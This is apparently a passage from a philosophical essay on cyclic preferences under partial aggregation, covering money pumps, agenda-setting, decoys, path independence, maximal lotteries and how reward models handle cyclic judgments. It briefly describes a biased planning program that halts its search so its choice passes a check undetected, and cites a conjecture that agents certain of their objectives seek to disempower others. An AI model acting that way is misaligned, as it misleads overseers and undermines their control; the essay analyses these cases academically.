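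### Does a loss show that the rule is irrational?

The practical claim about money pumps is that an agent with cyclic preferences will lose something it values. Whether it does depends on the offers it gets, what it knows about them and how it plans. A separate claim is that cyclic preferences are irrational because they make such a loss possible, whether or not it ever happens.

Gustafsson defends the second claim. He assumes that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what you could have kept for free, and that it is irrational to have a combination of preferences that would force you to be irrational in even one possible situation. On this view, it doesn't matter how rare money pumps are, because whether you are rational shouldn't depend on your luck in avoiding exploiters.

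Rabinowicz thinks that cyclic preferences leave an agent open to exploitation, but that this doesn't prove them irrational, because their rationality also depends on whether there are good grounds for them. He compares them with a case about belief. Suppose you expect somebody to brainwash you into doubting a claim for which you have good evidence. It is reasonable not to trust your later opinion, but a bookmaker could use the difference between your present and later opinions to sell you bets that together guarantee a loss. Rabinowicz admits that the comparison isn't perfect, because an agent with cyclic preferences doesn't expect its judgment to get worse.

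Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, also limits what arguments of this kind can show. She argues that the core requirements of standard decision theory can be justified as a means to an agent's ends only if the agent wants its choices to be stable over time and across contexts. A public health service has good reason to want this, because it will waste a lot of money if it abandons half-finished programmes whenever a new proposal wins a direct comparison, even if nobody is trying to exploit it.

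Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How vicious are cycles of intransitive choice?*, describe three kinds of context in which a careful thinker might still choose intransitively. In the first, the rule has an ethical justification, typically because the choice is made by or for a group. In the second, the justification is economic or pragmatic, as when the chooser has to weigh several attributes. In the third, what you get from an option depends on which options you reject. They argue that the usual money pump doesn't apply to the third kind, and they conclude that transitivity is a powerful requirement but not always an overriding one.

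Butler and Blavatskyy (2020) defend some cyclic choices between gambles. Such a cycle can arise with dice. Suppose the first of three dice is equally likely to show 2, 4 or 9, the second 1, 6 or 8, and the third 3, 5 or 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. If you are offered two of the dice at a time and must play against the one you reject, your choices should therefore form a cycle.

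ARC has the kind of ethical justification that Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe in their first category. But only belonging to their third category protects it from the money pump, and it belongs there only if the value of curing headaches depends on whether the rescuer turned down a chance to save a life. In the pairwise version without memory, the value doesn't depend on that, so this version can still be money-pumped.

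The irrationality argument also has a different force when the agent is choosing for other people. The professor who pays the dean $60 might be foolish, but he harms only himself. 999 people die because of the rescuer's choices, so her cyclic verdicts would be a serious problem even if Rabinowicz is right that they could be rational. She could use them to justify each swap to the people it affects, but not to explain to the 999 why she ended up saving only one person.

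### Do these arguments predict how advanced AI will behave?

Writers on AI safety have argued that a sufficiently advanced AI system wouldn't let others money-pump it, so its preferences will be coherent enough for us to describe it as maximizing expected utility (the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). Thornley objects that no theorem supports this. The theorems these writers cite either don't concern exploitation, concern beliefs rather than preferences, or have complete and transitive preferences as a premise. Money-pump arguments do connect preferences with exploitation, but they aren't theorems, because they rest on assumptions that one can reject. They are also usually meant to show what rationality requires, and predicting that an AI system will meet those requirements is a further step.

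Some forum writers answered that an agent with cyclic preferences would lose money each time it went around the cycle, which is enough to show that incoherence has a cost. But an agent without cyclic preferences may still not maximize expected utility, since its preferences can have gaps. Thornley's main point is that agents with gaps can avoid being pumped by remembering what they have turned down. This does little to help ARC, whose verdicts have no gaps but form a cycle.

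People who replied to *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* disagreed about whether the assumption matters. One thought that acyclic preferences are a more useful way to describe a system that acts by predicting the effects of its choices. Another objected that this makes the conclusion seem more obvious than it is, because a system that cares about the whole course of events is also trying to achieve something. A third rejected separability, arguing that success in some decision problems requires considering more than what is still achievable.

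If an agent's preferences are about the whole course of events, it might want to make a circular series of swaps and willingly pay to do so. A participant in *A confusion about preference orderings* objects that decision theory then has very little content, since almost any behaviour could count as satisfying some preference. Appealing to such preferences would also be an odd way to defend ARC, which is about how well off people end up and gives no value to the swaps themselves.

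AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) reaches the more modest conclusion that these arguments don't show that advanced AI must be coherent, but do suggest that there will be some pressure in that direction. For a system that applied ARC to one pair of options at a time, the pressure would come from losses like those in the rescue case. Its developers could replace the cyclic verdicts with a ranking, but they could also give the system a record of past options or have it plan over the whole series, and we can't predict from the losses alone which they would choose.

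## Can whoever sets the menu or the order of choices control the outcome?

A money pump needs somebody who keeps making offers, but arranging a single choice can also steer an agent. In the earlier example of three rescues, A saves one life, B spares 100 people a serious injury, and C spares a million people a headache. Suppose the rescuer compares two of them, drops the loser, and compares the winner with the third.

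| First comparison | Winner | Introduced last | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | B | C | C |
| B or C | C | A | A |
| A or C | A | B | B |

The option introduced last always wins. Each option in the cycle loses to only one other, and the first comparison eliminates the one that would beat the last option. For example, C loses only to A, and A has already lost to B by the time C appears.

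In longer cycles, an option can come last and still lose. In Mann's five-option case, curing one million headaches loses to curing two million and to saving a life. It wins if the order is two million headaches, one life, 100 injuries, 200 injuries and then one million headaches, because each new option beats the one before. But if curing two million headaches comes second to last, it beats whichever injury option is left and then beats curing one million.

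The person who sets the order can also get a terrible option chosen. If the rescuer considers the four options from the money pump in the same order, she saves one of the 1,000 people. She never compares saving one person with saving 1,000, because she eliminated the option of saving all 1,000 in the first round.

### Path independence

Choosing the tallest pupil in a school isn't open to this kind of control. You can pick the tallest in each class and then compare the winners, and you will get the same pupil however the school divides its classes. Economists call this property path independence. Charles Plott studied it in *Path independence, rationality, and social choice* (1973). Stewart, in *Path Independence and a Persistent Paradox of Population Ethics*, defines it as follows. If P(S) is the set of options you may choose from menu S, then for any two menus S and T,

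P(S ∪ T) = P(P(S) ∪ P(T)).

Under this condition, narrowing down each part of a menu first makes no difference to what you may finally choose. Any rule that follows the three pairwise verdicts violates it, because the three ways of dividing the menu lead to C, A and B, and the choice from the whole menu can't match all of them.

Stewart explains that path independence is equivalent to two simpler conditions together, contraction consistency and Aizerman's Axiom. Aizerman's Axiom requires that an impermissible option stays impermissible when you remove other impermissible options. Global relevance violates both in the running example, because removing A makes B impermissible and C permissible.

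Path independence is a weaker requirement than having a single ranking. A rule satisfies it if, for some set of rankings, the rule permits exactly the options that come first in at least one of them. But no set of rankings can reproduce the cycle. Since B is the only permissible choice from A and B, every ranking in the set would have to put B above A. By the same reasoning, each would also have to put C above B and A above C, which is impossible in a single ranking.

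Stewart applies the condition to a problem in population ethics called the Mere Addition Paradox. It concerns small, mixed and equal populations like those in Handfield's example, except that the added lives, and all the lives in the equal population, are barely worth living. The equal population has slightly more total welfare than the mixed one. Many people accept three judgments:

- Between small and mixed, you may choose mixed, since it only adds lives worth living.
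- Between mixed and equal, you must choose equal.
- Between small and equal, you must choose small.

If you compare mixed and equal first, equal wins but then loses to small. If you compare small and equal first, small wins, and you may then choose mixed over it. So anyone who accepts all three judgments has to let the order affect what is permissible. Stewart thinks this gives us more reason to doubt the judgments, because they conflict even with a weak condition on choice.

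Cato (2024), in *Acyclic population ethics and menu-dependent relations*, shows that the paradox arises even if we assume only that strict verdicts on pairs are transitive, which is a weaker condition. If small strictly beats equal and equal strictly beats mixed, small must strictly beat mixed, which contradicts the first judgment. Cato also constructs a theory that keeps all three judgments and satisfies contraction consistency. It ranks populations of the same size by total welfare, and it ranks a smaller population above a larger one if the smaller has higher average welfare, unless the larger one just adds people to the smaller. Its strict verdicts never form a cycle, because a population can only beat others that are at least as large, and total welfare decides between those of equal size.

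The order still matters under Cato's theory. The theory requires you to choose small if you consider all three populations together, but lets you choose mixed if somebody has eliminated equal first. So avoiding cycles isn't enough to make a rule independent of the order. Under ARC's pairwise verdicts, whoever sets the order has more power, because they can make an option compulsory, not just permissible.

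### Agenda-setting in voting

The chair of a committee can control a majority vote in the same way. The three friends who must share a snack prefer, by majority, apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples. A chair who wants cherries can hold the vote between apples and bananas first.

The classic result is a theorem that the political scientist Richard McKelvey published in 1976. It concerns policies that vary along two or more dimensions, such as tax rates and defence spending, and voters who each prefer policies closer to their own ideal. Usually, every policy would lose a majority vote to some other policy. McKelvey proved that in such cases a chair can find a series of votes leading from any policy to any other, even to one that every voter thinks is worse than the starting point.

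Control over an agent that follows ARC is more limited. On a finite menu without ties, an option can win only if a chain of victories leads from it to every other option. Sparing one person a headache, if added to Mann's five options, would beat none of them, so no order could make it win. In McKelvey's setting, by contrast, any policy can be reached if every policy loses to some other.

Voters can counter this by looking ahead. If cherries come last, the friend who likes apples best and cherries least should vote for bananas in the first round. Bananas then win both rounds. A rescuer can look ahead too. If C comes last, she can predict that choosing B in the first round will lead to C, while choosing A will lead to A. Since A beats C, she chooses A. But looking ahead only changes the order that a manipulator needs. With three options in a cycle, the winner is now the one that beats the last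 option, so the manipulator can still get any of the three.

The cycles also have different sources. Each friend has an ordinary ranking, and the cycle appears only when they vote. A committee's procedures may require it to vote on two proposals at a time, but a single rescuer who can see all her options doesn't have to eliminate them one by one. But she may be easier to manipulate than a committee, because a chair has to guess how people will vote, whereas anyone who knows the threshold and the claim strengths can work out what ARC requires.

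### Decoys

Under global relevance, the rescuer considers the whole menu at once, so the order doesn't matter. But somebody can change her choice by adding an option that she won't take. If the menu contains only B and C, she chooses C, which cures the headaches. An official who would rather prevent the injuries can add A, which saves the life, and the rescuer then chooses B.

The decoy can be something less serious than a death. Headache claims have strength 0.1 and the threshold is 0.005, so any competing claim stronger than 20 makes them irrelevant. The decoy's total also has to stay below B's 1,000, or the rule would select the decoy. Saving one person's arm, with a claim of strength 30, meets both conditions, and it would work just as well against a billion headaches.

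Within Voorhoeve's limits, adding an option can make a relevant claim irrelevant but not the reverse, so decoys can only hurt weaker claims. Someone who wants to cure the headaches has to keep the stronger claims off the menu instead. Outside those limits, a decoy can help weaker claims. In Mann's Apocalyptic Life for Headaches, adding an option in which everybody dies makes global relevance favour curing headaches over saving a life, if we measure each person's claim from the lowest level she could end up at.

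People who draw up options for others, such as a civil servant briefing a minister, are best placed to use decoys. They can do this without lying, as long as the decoy is really available.

An agent that searches for its own options has the same power. Suppose a planning program finds B and C first. It should cure the headaches if it stops there, but prevent the injuries if it continues until it finds A. A program biased towards one result could stop searching when its list of options favors that result, and anyone who checked its choice against the list would find no mistake. A program that ranks options by fixed scores can also stop too early, but it will then only miss better options, because searching further never reverses its ranking of two options it has already found.

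Decoys have less power under pairwise relevance. An undefeated option stays undefeated when another is added, unless the new option beats it. In Mann's Case 4, adding the option of saving one life makes no difference. But in the running example, A beats C, so adding A to a menu of B and C changes the choice from C to B even under Mann's rule.

Decoys can work on other rules too. Katz and Sandroni (2016), in *The Inevitability and Ubiquity of Cycling in All Feasible Legal Regimes*, imagine a doctor who can treat only one patient and ranks the candidates on three factors:

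| Factor | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Bea | Al | Chloe |
| Benefit from treatment | Chloe | Al | Bea |
| Fairness | Al | Bea | Chloe |

The patient who comes first on the most factors gets the treatment, and the doctor breaks any tie. Al beats either of the others in a direct comparison, so there is no cycle. But if all three arrive together, each comes first on one factor, so the doctor can treat Bea. A doctor who wants to treat Bea rather than Al therefore only needs Chloe to be there.

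### Three possible defences

One defence is to fix the menu in advance, which prevents anyone from adding a decoy later but leaves the power with whoever draws up the menu. A public body could limit that power by requiring the menu to include every feasible option. But a health service can nearly always spend its money on saving somebody's life. At a threshold of 0.005, claims weaker than 0.5 would then almost never count under global relevance, and the service would rarely have a reason to treat headaches. If it compares options in pairs and drops the losers, it also has to fix the order of the comparisons.

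Another defence is to compare all the options at once. Mann's rule selects an option only after every pair has been compared, so it chooses B from the cycle in any order. This is harder for a large organisation that divides up the work. Suppose one department compares A and B and recommends B, while another has only C to recommend. The board then compares B with C and chooses C, which cures the headaches. If the first department had compared A and C instead, it would have recommended A, and the board would have chosen B. Comparing everything at once also doesn't stop decoys, since global relevance already compares all the options and is still vulnerable to them.

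Another possibility is to first remove dominated options, meaning those that are worse for some people and better for nobody. Mann notes that Brown, too, considers combining this rule with global relevance. In the earlier menu of four options, the rule would remove the option of saving just one of the 1,000 people. But if that option saved somebody else instead, it would be better for that person, so it would stay in the menu and could still win. The rule also fails to remove the decoy A, which is better than B or C for the dying person. Mann's apocalyptic case with a survivor shows that a decoy can stay in the menu just because it spares one person a headache.

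The Schwartz set is a stricter filter, because it excludes options based on pairwise defeats. In Case 4, it leaves only the option that prevents 999 injuries and a million headaches. If we apply this filter before global relevance, a decoy has no effect when one option beats all the others. But A, B and C form a cycle, so the filter keeps all three, and A still makes the headaches irrelevant.

The table shows how the rules differ without any extra filter.

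| Can somebody change the choice by: | Eliminating options in pairs | Global relevance | Mann's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the order? | Yes | No | No |
| Adding an unchosen option that completes a cycle? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adding an option that loses to all the others? | No | Yes | No |

### Do legal systems have the same problem?

Katz and Sandroni argue that every workable legal system produces cycles. They prove that a system can avoid cycles only if it ranks all options and always requires people to choose the highest-ranked one available, with a free choice only between equals. They think such a system would be unacceptable. Suppose two activities affect only you, and one is worth a million dollars to you and the other one dollar. If the law lets you choose either, it must rank them equally. So if you may put a bystander at some risk for the million dollars, you may also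 impose the same risk for one dollar.

In one of their examples, a man would suffer serious burns to save a treasured manuscript, and the law lets him. If criminals threaten to burn him unless he helps rob a bank, he may help them and plead duress. But he may not help them if they only threaten to destroy the manuscript. He might get around this by borrowing money from a loan shark to pay them off. When he can't repay it, the loan shark threatens him with violence unless he commits a crime. He commits it, pleads duress, and has in effect committed a crime to save his manuscript.

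The law partly protects against this. The Model Penal Code, an influential American model for criminal statutes, denies the defence to anyone who recklessly put himself in a situation where he was likely to face duress. A court that applies this rule considers both how the man got into his situation and what options he had left. An agent that follows ARC can protect itself similarly by considering the options it has already given up.

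But the manuscript case is only partly like ARC. The law merely permits the man to risk burns or to help with the robbery, and his own preferences complete the cycle. Katz and Sandroni's argument against a single ranking also assumes that people should be free to make choices that affect only themselves. A public official choosing which strangers to help is making a choice that affects others, so the argument doesn't show that ARC's cycles are unavoidable.

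Their example from property law is a closer match, because the law itself produces the cycle. A dishonest owner sells the same property to three buyers in turn. The first buyer has priority over the second, who knew about the first sale. The second has priority over the third because the second registered before the third did. The third, who knew about neither earlier sale, has priority over the first, who never registered.

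Courts have long known about this problem and still have to decide who gets the property, though such cycles arise there only from unusual facts. A health service that compared programmes by ARC's pairwise verdicts could face a cycle whenever it had to choose between preventing deaths, serious injuries and minor ailments. The people proposing the programmes would then have an interest in what went on the menu and in what order.

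## Can a rule without a transitive ranking be an optimization target?

Designers who want a system to optimize a moral rule need a score, a function u that gives every option a number so that u(X) is at least as high as u(Y) exactly when the rule ranks X at least as high as Y. According to a theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, such a score exists for a finite set of options if and only if the preferences between them are complete and transitive.

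Any two numbers can be compared, and their order is transitive, so any preferences that a score reproduces must be complete and transitive. Conversely, complete and transitive preferences over finitely many options can always be reproduced by scoring each option by the number of options it is at least as good as, including itself. If X is at least as good as Y, then by transitivity X's score counts every option that Y's does, so it is at least as high. If X is strictly better than Y, X's score is higher because it also counts X, which Y's score does not.

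Applying the same scoring to A (save one life), B (spare 100 people a serious injury) and C (spare a million people a headache) gives each option a score of 2, because each is at least as good as itself and one other option. These equal scores reproduce none of the three verdicts. No other scores could reproduce all three, because the verdicts form a cycle and u(A) would have to be greater than itself.

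### A search that never settles

Many programs hold one option and switch whenever they find one that beats it in a pairwise comparison, without scoring every option. With A, B and C, such a search cycles through the options forever.

Stopping the program after a fixed number of moves makes the result depend on that number. A program that starts at A will be at B after 1,000 moves and at C after 1,001, so one more move changes its choice from preventing injuries to curing headaches. If the program moved only to options with higher scores, an extra move could only improve the result.

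A cycle can also keep a program from reaching a good option. Suppose option D saves 20 lives. With the same claim strengths as before (100 for a death, 10 for a serious injury and 0.1 for a headache) and the same relevance threshold of 0.005, D beats A by 2,000 to 100, B by 2,000 to 1,000 and C by 2,000 to 0. But if the program checks the options in the order B, C, A, D and switches to the first one that beats its current option, it will move from A to B to C and back to A without ever checking D.

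Better programming solves this part of the problem. The program can run a knockout, comparing each winner with the next option, and then check the final winner against every other option. If there are no ties, an undefeated option will always win the knockout. With 1,000 options, the knockout takes 999 comparisons and the check takes at most 999 more. If the winner fails the check, no option is undefeated, and the program needs one of the rules for choosing from a cycle. Mann's rule may then require comparing all 499,500 pairs, which takes longer but still finishes.

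### Scoring an option together with its menu

If a score can depend on the menu, it can reproduce the choices of any rule that permits at least one option in every menu. One such score gives an option 1 in menus where the rule permits it and 0 in all others. An optimizer that picks a highest-scoring option will then follow the rule exactly. For global relevance, the total strength of an option's relevant claims is a more informative score that also depends on the menu.

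This is optimization only in a thin sense, because the same method works even for Brown's absurd rule about odd and even numbers of options. And to calculate a score of 1 or 0, you first have to work out what the rule permits, so maximizing the score adds nothing.

Menu-dependent scores are also much less useful than ordinary ones, because a stored score can be wrong once the menu changes. A route planner can store a travel time and use it again tomorrow. Under global relevance, however, C scores 0 when A is available and 100,000 when B is the only alternative.

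These scores are also hard to use for comparing menus, which an agent has to do whenever it decides what options to create for itself. With ordinary scores, a menu is worth as much as its best option, and adding an option never makes it worse. Under global relevance, the highest score is 100,000 if the menu is B and C, but only 1,000 if it is A, B and C. A planner that tried to maximize the score it would later achieve would therefore give up resources to lose the ability to save the dying person. If the scores are instead 1 and 0, the highest score in every menu is 1, so the planner has no reason to prefer any menu to another.

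Finally, programs often solve a large problem by dividing it into parts and discarding the losing options in each. When the options form a cycle, the result depends on how the program divides them. The same failure of path independence lets people manipulate a rescuer by controlling the order of her choices, but here the program's own shortcuts cause it.

According to a theorem in *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, one ranking can explain what a rule permits from every menu formed from a finite set if and only if the rule satisfies two conditions. The first is contraction consistency. The second is that if the rule permits both X and Y from a menu, and permits Y from a larger menu containing the first, it must also permit X from the larger menu. For example, if two pupils tie for tallest in their class and one of them ties for tallest in the school, so does the other. A rule that follows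 the three pairwise verdicts and always permits at least one option violates contraction consistency, so no single set of scores can reproduce its choices from every menu.

### Best options and undefeated options

Amartya Sen's *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) distinguishes choosing a best option, which is at least as good as every alternative, from choosing a "maximal" option, which no alternative is better than.

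An agent can act sensibly without a complete ranking of its options. In the standard illustration, Buridan's ass starves between two haystacks because it can't decide which is better. If the ass can't compare the haystacks at all, neither is best. But no option is better than either haystack, and both are better than starving, so the ass can reasonably eat from either. The same goes for someone who can't compare a career as a judge with a career as a cellist.

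This doesn't help with A, B and C. As Mann notes, the Relevance View compares every pair of options, so an option is undefeated exactly when it is best. In the cycle, no option is undefeated or best.

### Choosing by lottery

Even if every option loses to another, there is always a random choice among them, called a maximal lottery, that no option beats on average. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) describes it as the best strategy in a two-player game. Each player names an option, and the player whose option wins the pairwise comparison receives the margin of victory from the other. In rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy is to play each move a third of the time, because then no opponent can expect to gain.

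John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that a maximal lottery exists. The lottery is almost always unique, and a computer can find it efficiently. Brandl and his co-authors study voting, where the margins are differences in numbers of votes. But the theorem requires only that one player gains what the other loses, so it also applies to margins of claim strength.

In the running example, B beats A by 900, C beats B by 99,000, and A beats C by 100. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of choosing A, B and C. The lottery's average margin against each option is:

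- against A: 900b − 100c
- against B: 99,000c − 900a
- against C: 100a − 99,000b

None of these average margins can be negative, or that option would beat the lottery. If you multiply the first by a, the second by b and the third by c, they add up to 0. All three probabilities must be positive in a three-way cycle, so each average margin must be 0. That makes c 9 times b and a 990 times b, so the probabilities are 99 percent for A, 0.1 percent for B and 0.9 percent for C.

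When the lottery selects C, which has a 0.9 percent chance, the rescuer cures headaches knowing that she is leaving someone to die whom she could save. In 1,000 such emergencies, she would do this about nine times. A defender of partial aggregation might point out that we often accept small risks of death for minor benefits, as when someone drives to a pharmacy for a headache pill, but the driver, unlike the rescuer, doesn't know that anybody will die.

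The figure of 0.9 percent is also misleading, because it depends heavily on the number of headaches. Each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, which gives these results:

| Number of headaches | Save the life | Prevent the injuries | Cure the headaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,999 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 10,001 | 0.01% | 10% | 90% |
| 20,000 | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| 1 million | 99% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
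| 1 billion | 99.999% | 0.0001% | 0.0009% |

In the first row, preventing the injuries beats both alternatives. In the other four, the pairwise verdicts form the same cycle, but the more headaches there are, the less likely the rescuer is to cure them. When the headaches only just outweigh the injuries, she cures them 90 percent of the time. A defender who could tolerate a 0.9 percent chance of this would surely not accept 90 percent, and it is hard to see why the dying person should be safer because more people have headaches. The lottery also gives preventing the injuries only a 0.1 percent chance in the original case, although both Voorhoeve's and Mann's rules select that option.

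Ignoring the margins wouldn't help. *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes* (Brandl, Brandt and Stricker, 2018) distinguishes lotteries that use the margins from lotteries that use only which option wins each pairwise comparison. The second kind would give each option in the cycle a one-third chance, however many headaches there were. The paper also proves that, in voting, only the lotteries that use margins are Pareto efficient, meaning that no other lottery would be better for some voters and worse for none.

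Part of the case for maximal lotteries in voting doesn't carry over to ARC. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig show that only maximal lotteries satisfy two consistency conditions. One is that if a method recommends the same result for two separate groups of voters, it should also recommend that result for the groups combined. ARC violates this condition even with two options. Suppose X saves a life and Y spares 11 other people a serious injury, so Y wins by 110 to 100. Among a second group of people, X cures 1,000 headaches and Y cures 1,001, so Y wins again. When the groups are combined, the headaches that X cures count against injuries, but the headaches that Y cures don't count against a death, so X wins by 200 to 110.

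A lottery also leaves the rescuer in the cycle after the draw, unless she commits herself to the result. If it selects C, she can still save the life, and A beats C. If it selects A, she can still prevent the injuries, and B beats A.

### Menus with no natural end

All these methods start from a finite list of options, but a system that manages a health budget can keep generating new ways to spend it. This is a special problem for global relevance.

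If any available use of the budget would save a life, competing claims weaker than 0.5, such as headaches, don't count anywhere in the menu. This is true even if the life-saving option would spend the whole budget on one person and lose to hundreds of alternatives.

Under global relevance, the system also can't calculate any option's total until it has found the strongest claim that competes with the claims in that option, whereas a route planner can time its first route before finding any others. If the system later finds a stronger claim, weaker ones may stop counting, and it then has to recalculate every total that included them.

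Some claims may also be much stronger than a claim to be saved from death, such as a claim to be spared years of torture. A competing claim with a strength above 2,000 would make serious injuries irrelevant, and one above 20,000 would make deaths irrelevant. Perhaps no claim is that strong, but the system can't establish this by examining the options it has already found.

Within Voorhoeve's limits, a verdict that a claim is irrelevant is final, but a verdict that it is relevant stays provisional unless the system has searched the whole menu or knows an upper limit on how strong a claim can be. If an infinite menu had no such limit, every claim might face a competing claim more than 200 times as strong. Then no claim would count, and every option would score 0.

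Open-ended menus are also difficult for ordinary optimizers, since there may be no highest score. But an ordinary optimizer can keep the best option it has found, and each replacement is an improvement. With pairwise relevance, a system can compare two options without knowing about any others, but repeatedly switching to an option that beats the current one may only take it around a cycle. To be sure that an option is undefeated, the system has to rule out every possible rival.

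Designers could make the problem manageable by giving the system a short list of options, but this gives power to whoever draws up the list. They could also set a maximum claim strength, but then someone must decide, before seeing the options, how much any person could have at stake.

### Does a powerful agent need a single ranking?

One argument that optimization requires a transitive ranking is based on uncertainty. A powerful agent will rarely know exactly what its actions will lead to, and according to the standard theory it should maximize expected utility. To do that, it needs both a ranking and a measure of how far apart the outcomes are. Suppose three outcomes have scores of 3, 2 and 1. A coin toss between the first and the last averages 2, the same as the middle outcome. If the scores are 10, 2 and 1, the order is unchanged, but the coin toss averages 5.5, which is better than the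 middle outcome.

ARC's pairwise verdicts can form a cycle, so they don't even provide a transitive ranking. Brown's rule permits every option in the cycle, but Brown notes that it can't be extended to uncertain outcomes by maximizing expected social utility. An agent could use another method, but Kowalczyk's case of the ship in fog shows how hard it is to find a good one.

A less demanding view is that an agent's preferences can be incomplete as long as they can be completed without violating transitivity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in thinking that rationality requires this. An agent that can't compare the two careers meets the requirement, but one that follows ARC's pairwise verdicts doesn't.

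An agent can still act without a single ranking. A program that applies Mann's rule to a fixed list of rescues will always give an answer, and it can explain that answer by pointing to the claims involved. A program that advises a hospital on a few proposals at a time doesn't need scores it can reuse or average. The case for a single ranking is much stronger for a system that has to make long plans, create its own options and act under uncertainty.

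*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley 2019) argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives, such as autonomous weapons and systems that allocate medical resources, shouldn't have a single certain ranking. Eckersley starts from theorems in population ethics, many of them by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. Each theorem takes several principles that seem hard to deny and shows that together they require a cycle of populations, each better than the next. A system with a complete and transitive ranking must therefore violate at least one of the principles. Since there is no agreement about which to give up, Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build one of the violations into a system.

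The alternative is to make the objective uncertain, for example by leaving some pairs of options unranked. Eckersley proves that leaving one pair in a cycle unranked is never enough. In the running example, if the system keeps the verdicts that B beats A and C beats B, transitivity requires it to rank C above A, so it can't leave only that pair unranked. It has to leave at least two pairs unranked.

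The result depends on which two verdicts the system drops. If it keeps only the verdict that A beats C, then A and B are both undefeated, and it may save the life or prevent the injuries but not cure the headaches. If it keeps only the verdict that B beats A, then B and C are undefeated, and it may cure the headaches. A defender of partial aggregation would presumably choose the first. Either choice turns the cycle into a set of gaps, so the system can choose an undefeated option, as Sen suggests, but it gives up two of ARC's verdicts.

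The other way is to assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Every ranking gets at least one verdict in a cycle wrong, so for a cycle with n verdicts, the probabilities of error must add up to at least 1, and at least one verdict must have a probability of error of 1/n or more. With A, B and C, this minimum is one-third. The system can achieve it by giving equal probability to three rankings:

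| Ranking, best first | Verdict it gets wrong |
|---|---|
| C, B, A | A beats C |
| B, A, C | C beats B |
| A, C, B | B beats A |

The system still needs a way to choose. Eckersley suggests that it could take the option most likely to be best if that option is far enough ahead of the second, and otherwise ask a human to decide. Here each option has a one-third chance of being best, so the system would ask. Following the more probable verdict on each pair would recreate the original cycle, because B is better than A, C is better than B, and A is better than C, each with probability two-thirds.

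Eckersley's argument therefore gives only limited support for making a system follow ARC. Eckersley opposes certainty about a single ranking, but each of the rankings the argument allows is transitive, and a system whose outputs break the bounds is described as having "self-contradictory, non-transitive preferences". Eckersley also treats a cycle as a sign that we are unsure which verdicts are right. Some people who feel torn about the headaches may accept that, but a committed defender of ARC is sure that all three verdicts are correct and that no ranking of the options is the true one.

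Eckersley also makes two conjectures about powerful agents, but proves neither. The first is that an agent that is certain of its open-ended objective will almost always try to disempower others, because they might interfere. The second is that an agent with an uncertain objective will do so only if the others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. Even if both are true, they give no reason to expect an agent with cyclic preferences to be safer, because it can be completely certain of its preference between every pair of options.

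## How do methods for training AI handle preferences that run in circles?

No published AI system appears to have been trained on Aggregate Relevant Claims or any other form of partial aggregation. But researchers have studied how to train AI on cyclic preferences, because developers pool the judgments of many people. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) notes that pooled judgments can form a cycle, as the three friends' votes on a snack did. The same methods can be applied to the three verdicts on A (save one life), B (spare 100 people a serious injury) and C (spare a million people a headache).

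### One score for each answer

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

Most reward models take the Bradley–Terry form, in which the difference between two scores gives the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

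P(X preferred to Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(Y) − r(X)))

Here r(X) and r(Y) are the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent, and a lead of 2.2 gives 90 percent.

Suppose three answers recommend A, B and C, and raters follow ARC's pairwise verdicts 90 percent of the time. To match their choices, the model would have to score B 2.2 above A and C 2.2 above B. C would then score 4.4 above A, so the model would predict that raters choose A over C about 1 percent of the time, when they do so 90 percent of the time.

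If raters see each pair equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50 percent for every comparison. Scoring B one point above A and C one point above B would raise those two predictions to 73 percent, but lower the prediction for A over C to 12 percent. Training penalizes confident errors heavily, so the error on A over C would add more to the total penalty than the other two improvements would remove.

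If raters see one pair only a tenth as often as the others, the model fits the verdict on that pair poorly and the other two better. When the rare pair is A and C, for example, the model predicts an 81 percent chance of each of the other two verdicts and a 5 percent chance of A over C.

| Pair that raters rarely see | Resulting ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| A and C | C, B, A |
| A and B | A, C, B |
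| B and C | B, A, C |

So whoever decides which pairs to show the raters can put any of the three options on top, without changing anyone's judgment.

This problem doesn't affect every version of ARC. A reward model scores an answer to a particular prompt, and the prompt can list the whole menu. Raters who use Voorhoeve's global test of relevance will prefer B if the prompt lists all three options and C if it lists only B and C. Ordinary scores can represent both preferences because they can differ from prompt to prompt. The cycle returns only if raters judge each pair of answers as though the third option didn't exist.

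### Learning the comparisons themselves

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replaced the reward model with a preference model, which estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer one answer to another and so can represent a cycle. They looked for a policy (a set of probabilities for giving each possible answer) that no other policy beats on average. This is the same idea as a maximal lottery, but it uses the probability of being preferred instead of the margin.

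In one example, three types of people have preferences that together form a cycle among three answers. If one type is slightly rarer than the others, a language model trained on Bradley–Terry scores always gives the same answer, and a tiny change in the population can switch it to another. The Nash policy gives each answer close to a third of the time, and these proportions change only gradually with the population.

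Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found a simpler way to train such a policy. The system produces several attempts at a task, a preference model compares them in pairs, and each attempt's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. They proved that one system playing against itself can replace two separately trained opponents.

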